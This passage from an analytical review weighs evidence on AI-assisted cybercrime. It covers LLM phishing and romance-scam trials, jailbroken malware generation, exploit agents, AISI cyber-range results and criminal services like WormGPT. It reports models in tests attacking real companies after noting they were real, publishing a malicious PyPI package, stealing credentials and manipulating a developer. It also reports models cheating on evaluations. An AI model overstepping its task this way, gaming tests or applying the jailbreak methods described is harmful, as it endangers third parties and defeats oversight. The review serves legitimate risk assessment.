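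Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a friendship or romance over weeks before steering the victim towards a fake investment. For seven days, 22 participants texted with two partners they believed were both people. One was a human operator and the other a language model that imitated human texting habits.

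Participants trusted the model more than the human (p = 0.007, so a difference at least this large would be rare if there were no real one). When the partners eventually made a request, 46% complied with the model's and 18% with the human's, a difference of about six people in a group of 22. Each participant talked to both partners, which removes some of the variation between people that affects the email trials, but the size of the model's advantage remains very uncertain.

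Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested. Most of the messages were simply friendly, and were harmful only because of what the sender intended to do later.

### From a click to a theft

None of these experiments covered a whole attack. The table shows what each tested at the five stages.

| Experiment | Choosing targets | Gathering facts | Writing or talking | Delivery | Collecting money or credentials |
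|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | No, all MPs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heiding and colleagues | No, volunteers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, clicks only |
| Heiding and Lermen | No, volunteers | No | Yes | Partly | No, clicks only |
| Czybik and colleagues | Partly, public staff addresses | Yes | Yes | Partly, filter bypassed | No, clicks only |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | No, paid participants | No | Yes | Yes, by telephone | Invented information only |
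| Gressel and colleagues | No, recruited participants | No | Yes | No | No, a test request |

Recruitment can raise or lower click rates. People who have signed up for a university study and agreed to receive emails have a reason to open one about research, which may have helped Heiding and colleagues reach a 54% click rate. Czybik and colleagues' participants had not volunteered, but the university had warned them a week earlier to expect imitation phishing and delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered their click rates.

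Spam filters are another obstacle for real offenders. Heiding and colleagues discarded control emails that filters blocked during testing and reworded the one they used. They had expected fewer than 5% of the control group to click, but 11.5% did, so their result probably overstates how well ordinary spam works. No filter blocked their AI-written emails. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's filter to let everything through. This may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails they tested on it.

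Better filters could change this. Heiding and colleagues asked language models to rate how suspicious emails were, including the 51 AI-written ones from their own trial. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51, while GPT-4o flagged 15%. Claude raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, which would be too high for a company that receives thousands of emails a day.

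After the click, the victim still has to type in a password or card number, the stolen details have to work, and the money has to leave the account. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", but they had only opened a web page. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, told Reuters about a real scam in which he had also entered his credit card details, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

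Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a theft, so they used figures from marketing. Between 0.6% and 7.9% of marketing clicks become sales, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. At those rates, the 54 clicks from 100 of their automated emails would lead to about one theft, with a range of 0.3 to 4. The true rate could be higher if phishing victims are more vulnerable than shoppers, or lower if they realise their mistake on the fake page. Some simulated campaigns also record whether people enter a password, which is closer to a loss than a click is.

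### Why a cheaper email could matter

Even if language models are no more persuasive than human writers, they could still increase crime by reducing the work each attempt takes. Hazell argues that attackers who research every target by hand have time for only a few, so they choose the people with the most money or power. If research and writing took almost no effort, personal attacks on much less valuable targets would also be worthwhile, and the same success rate would produce more victims.

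Heiding and colleagues modeled an offender's earnings from these emails. Expected revenue per email is the amount stolen in a successful attack, times the click rate, times the chance that a click leads to a theft (the conversion rate). Using their estimate of $136 per theft and the median conversion rate, the expected revenue is $1.72 for an automated email ($136 × 0.538 × 0.0235) and $1.73 for one written by experts.

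In Heiding and colleagues' economic model, automated phishing earns more because each email takes less of the offender's time. They assume that an automated email takes one minute and costs five cents for computing and internet addresses, while an email written by experts takes half an hour and costs one cent. After they subtract the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the automated method earns $98 an hour and the experts' method earns $1.20. They estimate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

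But the experts wrote one email for 24 people, so their half hour of work averaged 75 seconds per recipient. With that figure in the model, they would earn about $80 an hour, close to the figure for the automated method. Heiding and colleagues reply that one text suits a small, similar group but not a large and varied one. Their reply is reasonable for spear phishing but less convincing for offenders who send the same false notice to every customer of a bank, because their writing costs per message are already close to zero.

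The projected profits are also sensitive to the click rate. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the automated system would take 260 hours and cost $16,120. At the median conversion rate, an offender would recover that cost after about 9,900 emails. With the 10% click rate from Czybik and colleagues' trial instead of 54%, the offender would need to send about 70,000. An offender might avoid most of that cost by renting the tool.

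In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, automated emails were less persuasive than a researcher's emails but cost less per click, which supports the argument about cost. Each automated email cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher needed seven minutes per email. At the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55 an hour, that time comes to about $17 per click, and at the global average wage it comes to just over $1.

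The possible savings are largest in long scam conversations. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the roughly 300 workers at one scam operation in Myanmar worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. Managers took over when the victim was ready to invest. The experiment with 22 people suggests that a language model could do at least some of the workers' job. It is less clear whether it would save the operators much, because many of the people doing that job are trafficking victims whom the operators force to work.

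## Laboratory tests of malicious code and computer intrusion

A phishing email only has to fool its reader, but malicious code has to work on a computer. Researchers can test it directly by running it on an isolated machine, although "it works" can mean several things. A result can clear any of five bars, each harder than the last:

1. The code compiles, which means that a computer can translate it into a program.
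2. The program runs without crashing.
3. It does what the user asked for. A program meant to record passwords might run smoothly and record nothing.
4. It works on a realistic target, such as a copy of a company's network.
5. It works against active defenders, who can notice the attack and respond.

A successful laboratory test is less impressive if an expert repaired the code along the way or the researchers told the model where to find the weakness.

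### Code from early ChatGPT

In *From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT*, Gupta, Akiri and colleagues (2023) used a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to write code resembling famous malware. One example was WannaCry, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Some answers contained code for individual tasks. Others were outlines that gave each function a name and a comment describing what it should do, but no code to do it. The code "often resembled pseudocode", an informal sketch of a program that a computer can't run.

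Gupta and colleagues give examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how much of the code would have compiled. They worried that even an outline could teach an attacker how such a program is structured. That would help an attacker only modestly, since analyses of WannaCry had been public for years.

In May 2023, Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues tried to build seven kinds of malware and two attack tools with three systems based on OpenAI's models, and ran the code they obtained (*An Attacker's Dream?*, 2023). The longest program was about 400 lines. ChatGPT refused three of the nine requests, but one of the five jailbreaks the researchers tried produced code for all nine. The uncensored model Davinci-003 wrote all nine programs without a jailbreak. Auto-GPT, an early agent that split a goal into smaller tasks and wrote its own prompts, also wrote all nine, as long as the researchers listed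 the functions they wanted.

Almost all of this code needed repairs. Some programs lacked only an address or a software library, while others had logic errors or missing functions. The researchers spent an average of 42 minutes repairing each program from ChatGPT, and none took more than 90 minutes. After these repairs, which required programming skill, all nine did what the researchers wanted on test computers.

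When the researchers gave Auto-GPT only a general goal, such as writing ransomware, it produced no code in any of the nine cases. Users therefore had to know what the malware should do. This may not have been very difficult, because ChatGPT had supplied the lists of functions for the six simpler programs.

Pa Pa and colleagues also tested the programs against security software. Five antivirus products detected an average of 22% to 29% of them, depending on which model wrote the code, and a more advanced product detected none. But the study did not compare them with new malware written by people, which might have evaded detection just as often. When the researchers asked the models to disguise the code, detection usually rose, because the models used simple methods that security companies already knew. No defenders were monitoring the test computers.

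### Agents and published flaws

Attackers often break into systems by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner doesn't want. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could exploit vulnerabilities without help. They chose 15 known flaws in real open-source software, nearly all from a public database, and rebuilt the vulnerable systems in a sealed environment. Known flaws remain useful to attackers because many owners are slow to install the fixes. The agent was simple, with 91 lines of code connecting a model to tools such as a web browser and a command line.

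GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it had a description of each flaw and five tries. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. GPT-4 probably wasn't just recalling answers from its training, because it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended. However, it could search the web, which may have more information about a flaw than the official description.

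GPT-4 succeeded on only 40% of its individual tries. If each try had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, so repetition alone could explain a rate as high as 87%. A failed try in a sealed test uses only computing time, but on a live network it might also alert the owner.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%), though it identified the right flaw in five cases. In 2024, then, a model could attack a fairly realistic target if someone told it what was wrong with the software, but rarely otherwise.

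Fang and colleagues also estimated the savings over a human expert. Each try cost $3.52 and 40% succeeded, so each success cost $8.80. They assumed that an expert would need half an hour, or $25 at $50 an hour. But no experts attempted the same 15 flaws, so the experiment didn't measure uplift over a skilled person. The researchers also ran two common vulnerability scanners, which found nothing, but those tools can't exploit flaws by themselves and didn't suit several of the 15.

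*Agentic AI Security* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 agents broke into practice websites without knowing the flaws beforehand. Real software was harder, but the 7% result was partly due to using a single simple agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the same group later used teams of agents that shared information and could exploit flaws that had not been described to them in advance.

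### From puzzles to simulated networks

Many tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, moved on to building simulated networks called cyber ranges. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, it did so because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented security monitoring poorly.

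AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models. It describes the exponential curve as an imperfect model rather than a prediction. AISI also limits how much text a model may process in these tests, so the results understate what the best models can do.

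The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from first exploring the network to taking control of all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to do so. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial systems.

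These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes the same limitation for the second model to finish The Last Ones.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. One of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

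| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
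| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The true success rates are uncertain because there were so few runs. Three successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 12 in 12 with any rate above about 74%. But the improvement within eight months is far too large to be chance, especially since the later network was harder. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show how reliably the model can break into Zero Energy, but not what share of real companies it could break into.

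GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The target was realistic and the model had no human help during the attack. However, Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching, so the run wasn't a test against active defenders. The NCSC still called for a response to "a major step change" in AI's offensive ability, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that it advised organisations to reassess their resilience now.

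### Other tests of the newest models

Results on real software are more mixed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category and never broke into a fully hardened target.

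OpenAI's own specialists got further in a separate test. Socket reports that they used GPT-6 Astra to find several previously unknown flaws in operating systems. Within 12 hours, the model had also written a working exploit against a hardened kernel, the core of an operating system. An attacker would need limited access to the machine before using this exploit to gain more control.

The age of the flaws also affects the results. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write a complete, working exploit for a flaw it has been given, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have encountered some of the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, 39% is probably a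 better guide to how it would handle a newly discovered flaw. GPT-4's 87% in 2024 was on a set of flaws that differed in difficulty, so the lower score doesn't show that models have become worse.

Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that nobody had known about. The staff were working with the models and wanted them to succeed, so this is better evidence of the models' value to defenders than of what an outsider could do.

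Some successes in tests may also come from breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models for this, and all of them took prohibited shortcuts in some tasks. Using a shortcut that exists only because of the test's design is little evidence of what a model could do on a real network. But a real attacker has no rules to follow, and an unexpected way in would be just as useful as the intended one.

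### What customers and beginners could do

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. OpenAI announced before Astra's release, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its internal safety rules.

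In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, the released version of Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of successful attacks is hard to estimate from these refusal rates. A long intrusion requires many answers, any of which the model might refuse, but an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

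None of these guardrails would protect against an equally capable open-weight model. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that these results don't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do after a similar delay, offenders could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra on their own computers during 2027.

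It is less clear how much any of this helps a beginner. Pa Pa and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and AISI in its range tests measured how well models performed after specialists had set them up. They didn't compare beginners with and without a model. Auto-GPT failed when given general goals, which suggests that a beginner would have gained little from it in 2023. A user needs to know much less if a model can take over Zero Energy unaided. But AISI's staff had connected the model to the network and removed its safeguards, and a beginner would have to find a way to do both.

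### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several tests accidentally went beyond the laboratory. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It disclosed a fourth in a longer assessment in September.

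All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.

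Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware. The model stole credentials from that system and used them to get into the company's database.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

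These targets were real, unlike those in a simulated network, but they were not necessarily difficult. In the three incidents in the July report, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. They also had a very wide choice of targets. One success after scanning 9,000 is possible even if almost all the others were secure. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. This is a warning about ordinary companies' defences, but it doesn't show that the models could have beaten a security team that was looking for them. PyPI's automated security did remove the malicious package.

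In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which appeared to interpret everything they found as part of the exercise. But by September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that interpretation and that they had pursued their task recklessly. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents.

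AISI also had an incident in late July, though it had given the models internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer.

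None of this is evidence of criminal use, because the attacks began with testers' instructions and no offender chose the victims or profited from what the models took. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but an offender using an uncensored model would not face such filters.

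## Criminal AI services bought and tested

An offender who wants a model without guardrails can download one, or pay a seller who claims to have built one for criminals. Researchers can buy from the same sellers and test the products. Lin and colleagues did this in 2023 for the paper *Malla*, and obtained nine criminal AI services. Unlike most of the laboratory tests, theirs covered products that offenders could buy, although the requests still came from researchers.

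### Finding the sellers

Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 12 October 2023. GPT-4 made a first selection, which the researchers checked by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a malicious AI service, covering 14 services from 11 sellers. The trade was small but growing, with the number of listings rising from two to 12 in July and August 2023.

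Prices ranged from $0.78 for 50 messages with DarkGPT to $199 a month for BLACKHATGPT. Lin and colleagues point out that even BLACKHATGPT cost about half as much as Charybdis, a ready-made worm on sale for $399. But two months of BLACKHATGPT would have cost about as much as the worm, and the buyer would still have had to get BLACKHATGPT to produce working malware.

The researchers also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people publish chatbots. An automatic filter for unsuitable content flagged 571 candidates, and the researchers asked each for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. They counted a project as malicious if it gave a usable answer in at least one of three tries at a request. A jailbroken chatbot could therefore be counted even if its maker had no interest in crime. These free projects make up 93% of the 212 Mallas in the study,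 so the total is a poor measure of the size of the criminal trade.

The researchers always asked sellers for a free sample first. They received two services free and paid for ten others. Three of the ten, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, never arrived, although their websites advertised automatic access by email after payment. Other customers had complained on the forums that WormGPT's sellers took their money too. DarkBERT's seller grew suspicious of the researchers' questions and refused to deal with them.

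As a result, the researchers did not test WormGPT or FraudGPT, the two most famous products. These might have been better than the nine services they did test, or they might have been little more than websites.

### Familiar models under new names

Most of the services were mainstream models under new names. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, which showed that they used OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. BadGPT's network traffic and XXXGPT's page on Poe showed that they used GPT-3.5. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were jailbreak prompts rather than models.

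The models behind DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT were harder to identify, because these services ran on the sellers' own servers. Lin and colleagues gave six candidate models 20 requests for malicious code and used the 15,114 answers to train a classifier, a program that guesses which model wrote an answer. On answers whose source they knew, its precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that 87% of its attributions to a model were correct and that it recognised 87% of the answers each model had written.

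The classifier attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. It could only choose among six candidate models, so it would have misidentified any service built on another model. But other evidence supported its results. For example, EscapeGPT's traffic contained GPT-3.5's name.

Of the 198 free projects, 196 used models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Lin and colleagues recovered 182 different jailbreak prompts from the projects and services together.

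The researchers also tested whether the paid services offered anything that free jailbreaks did not. Of 744 jailbreaks published online, 96 still worked on GPT-3.5. They used these to generate malicious code and compared it with the code from the services. In one case, a service and a free jailbreak produced the same program, apart from the comments. The services may still have saved customers some trouble, since most of the published jailbreaks had stopped working.

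### Best and worst products

For the main test, Lin and colleagues took 31 requests from the sellers' advertisements: 21 for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They submitted each request to every service three times.

Code had to compile and get past VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. Emails had to get past a spam filter called OOPSpam and be easy to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. Phishing websites had to work in a browser and get past VirusTotal. The last three columns show the share of answers that passed every check.

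| Service | Model or method | Price | Code | Emails | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | Jailbreak prompt | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
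| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | Jailbreak prompt | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and was no better at anything than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

The choice of model doesn't account for the differences either. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, yet their scores for code were 67%, 19% and 5%. They differed mainly in how often they produced any code at all. EscapeGPT did so for 78% of the requests, BadGPT for 35%, and XXXGPT, which charged $90 a month for its jailbreak, for 14%.

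Passing these checks also does not mean that an attack would succeed. Compiling is the most basic requirement for malicious code, and a harmless program would easily get past VirusTotal. Lin and colleagues therefore reviewed 30 of the programs and 30 of the websites that had passed. Four programs and three websites were not malicious, while the others had functions such as deleting files, stealing browser cookies or imitating a real company's website.

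WolfGPT's emails seem to have done well because they were short. They averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other services, and OOPSpam relies heavily on counting words typical of spam, which are fewer in a short email. WolfGPT's score is also based on only 15 emails, of which 10 passed.

### Exploits that did not work

Lin and colleagues tested some of the code on real software. They installed a version of VICIdial, an open-source program for call centres, that had two known flaws that let an outsider interfere with its database. The nine services wrote 50 exploits for these flaws, of which 22 compiled, but none of those worked.

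Only five attempted the right type of attack. Most of the others printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the public web page about it. The requests again came from advertisements and only pointed to that page, so a model without web access had little information to work with.

The researchers then tried 39 exploits on WebGoat, a training system that its makers deliberately filled with security flaws. These were the same 22 plus 17 written for a flaw in a Siemens device, which the researchers didn't have. Seven worked, all written by XXXGPT or BadGPT. Some services could therefore produce a textbook attack, but none could adapt one to the software the customer wanted to break into.

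The GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested in 2024 was far better than the criminal services at exploiting published vulnerabilities, but it had a stronger model and tools for trying out attacks. The criminal services offered little more than a chat window.

### Would the phishing fool anyone?

Lin and colleagues surveyed 83 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out whether the emails and websites would deceive people. Each participant judged whether nine emails and nine websites were phishing. Some were genuine, some were phishing from before GPT-3.5's release, and some were written by the services.

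| | Called phishing: emails | Called phishing: websites |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the services | 78% | 73% |
| Ordinary phishing | 69% | 58% |

Participants were more suspicious of the services' emails and websites than of ordinary phishing. The difference for emails was about nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 16. The true uncertainty is larger because each person judged several emails, so the answers are not independent. The 15-point difference for websites is more reliable.

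The participants were looking for phishing, and they also labelled nearly four in ten genuine emails as phishing. They couldn't see sender or web addresses because the services hadn't supplied any. So unlike the results of trials with real deliveries, these percentages don't estimate how many people would fall for such messages in their own inboxes.

The type of scam may explain the result better than the quality of the writing. About 77% of the services' emails urgently demanded an action such as a password reset or a transfer of funds, compared with 30% of the ordinary ones. Most of the ordinary emails invited the reader to call a number, reply or open a document, which is less obviously suspicious. The services were following prompts taken from the advertisements, so a customer who asked for a better-designed scam might have got better results.

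### WormGPT's income

Lin and colleagues also estimated WormGPT's revenue. They found a bitcoin address and an ether address that its seller used for payments. Payments to such addresses are public, and these two received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The researchers valued them at $28,325, or nearly $16,000 a month.

The dollar figures in *Malla* can't be right, however. They are almost exactly the prices of one bitcoin and one ether on 13 October 2023 ($26,745 and $1,543, according to the news site Forkast), but the seller had received about a quarter of a bitcoin and 2.4 ether.

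| Currency | Payments | Coins received | Value given in *Malla* | Value at prices on 13 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 27 | 0.2414 | $26,783 | $6,457 |
| Ether | 57 | 2.4116 | $1,542 | $3,721 |
| Total | 84 | | $28,325 | $10,178 |

Changes in the exchange rate can't account for the difference. Weiss (2023) reported in November that bitcoin had reached $37,935, its highest price in more than 18 months. Even at that price, 0.2414 bitcoin would have been worth only about $9,200.

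The seller's revenue was therefore probably closer to $10,000 than $28,000. The average payment would then be $121, close to the advertised subscription of €109 a month, rather than the $337 implied by the original total.

Neither total measures crime. The 84 payments came from at most 84 customers, and fewer if anyone renewed. Some may have been journalists, security companies or curious people with no plan to commit a crime. Others may have paid and received nothing, as Lin and colleagues did, and a seller earns the same whether or not he delivers. According to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), an account by a security company, the seller announced the end of the service on 8 August 2023. The last payment arrived five weeks later.

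Revenue could also understate the harm. The seller may have received payments at other addresses, and a single customer could have used the tool to steal far more than the subscription cost. The payments do show that people were interested enough to pay for the tool.

The free malicious projects on FlowGPT had an average of 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. Lin and colleagues find this alarming, but many of those users may have just wanted a chatbot that would talk about anything.

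### Looking for the services' work in real attacks

Lin and colleagues also searched for signs that offenders had used the services' output, starting with malicious code. VirusTotal identifies every file it has scanned by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. None of the services' programs had a hash that was already in its records. But changing a single character in a file changes its hash, and a language model rarely writes the same program twice, so two customers who made the same request would probably have received files with different hashes.

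For emails and websites, the researchers could look for similar texts as well as identical ones. They used software that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. They then calculated each pair's cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two lists are that has a maximum of 1, and treated anything above 0.9 as a possible match. They compared the services' emails and pages with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages collected since November 2022. The highest similarity was 0.64 for emails and 0.84 for web pages, so there were no matches.

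Even a perfect test could easily have missed the services' customers in a sample of only 71 emails. If 2% of all phishing emails came from these services, a random sample of 71 would have a 24% chance (0.98⁷¹) of containing none.

The sample of web pages was large enough, but the researchers had too little to compare it with, because each service had created pages from only five requests. A customer who wanted to imitate a different bank would have received a different page, which might have scored well below 0.9. Interpreting the result requires knowing how similar a service's pages usually are when the requests differ. Without that, the search can rule out close copies of the researchers' own samples, but not wide use of the services.

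### A strong warning from mixed results

*Malla* is much better evidence that a market for criminal AI services existed than that its products were dangerous. Lin and colleagues didn't give the services to any unskilled people, none of the exploits worked on the software they were meant for, and the phishing was easier to recognise than ordinary phishing. They still write that with these services, "even individuals with limited technical skills can now produce complicated cyberattacks", and they call WormGPT's revenue "staggering" and the threat unprecedented.

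DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, also describes the services as not very effective "by and large", but adds that the market may not need a high success rate. This is reasonable, since a customer can discard nine bad emails and send the tenth to a million people. EscapeGPT's websites also all passed the checks. An offender could have bought a useful product in 2023, but had no reliable way of knowing which one to choose.

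The four services with the highest scores for code also disappeared quickly. By March 2024, only CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT were still available. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models on 4 January 2024, and EscapeGPT's website shut down. Using a mainstream company's model gave the sellers a good product for very little work, but the company could unintentionally end their business by retiring the model.

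### The market by 2026

Most accounts of the later market come from security companies with a commercial interest in the threat, and they disagree about how serious it is. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) calls criminal AI "operational", based on what the company saw in underground forums and channels. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes real demand but an unstable market full of hype, in which some sellers offer little more than a public model at an inflated price. Rapid7's view fits better with Hughes and colleagues' finding that forum discussion of dedicated criminal models had declined since early 2024.

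Later products kept the WormGPT name but used different models. The original used GPT-J, a free model from 2021, according to SOCRadar. The day after it closed, a seller advertised Evil-GPT as the best alternative. SOCRadar also reports that Cato Networks, another security company, examined two later products called WormGPT and found that one ran on Mixtral and the other on Grok, both mainstream models.

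SOCRadar bought access to one of the current versions with cryptocurrency in 2026 and received it through the messaging app Telegram within about an hour. The chatbot wrote a working imitation of Google's sign-in page and a program for recording keystrokes, which SOCRadar says anyone could easily find online. Its ransomware hardly worked. SOCRadar called the experience "mediocre at best", which is more convincing than most vendors' claims because a frightening result would have been better for its business. But SOCRadar tried only a few requests and published no success rates that could be compared with those from 2023.

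Customers also risked having their details exposed. In February 2026, someone posted what they said was the customer database of a website called wormgpt.ai, with the email addresses and payment details of more than 19,000 users. SOCRadar found no verifiable connection between the site and the original seller. If the database is genuine, far more people signed up than the 84 payments from 2023 suggest, but it doesn't show what they did with the product.

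The sellers of Xanthorox, a newer service, charged $300 a month and claimed it ran an uncensored model on their own computers. Ciancaglini and Sancho, of the security company Trend Micro, report in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that Xanthorox appeared to send customers' requests to one or more mainstream models, probably including Google's Gemini. They found no criminal group running a competitive model that it had built itself. They expect sellers to keep using jailbreaks, since training a good model costs far more than misusing someone else's.

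According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, the market had settled around a few lasting sellers. Rapid7 still found many short-lived brands, some of which it calls "scam-of-the-month" services. It reports entry prices of a few dozen dollars and prices in the thousands for professional systems, but warns that these are only rough figures because prices change quickly. It also says that most FraudGPT customers use it to run scams rather than to write complex malware, but gives no figures.

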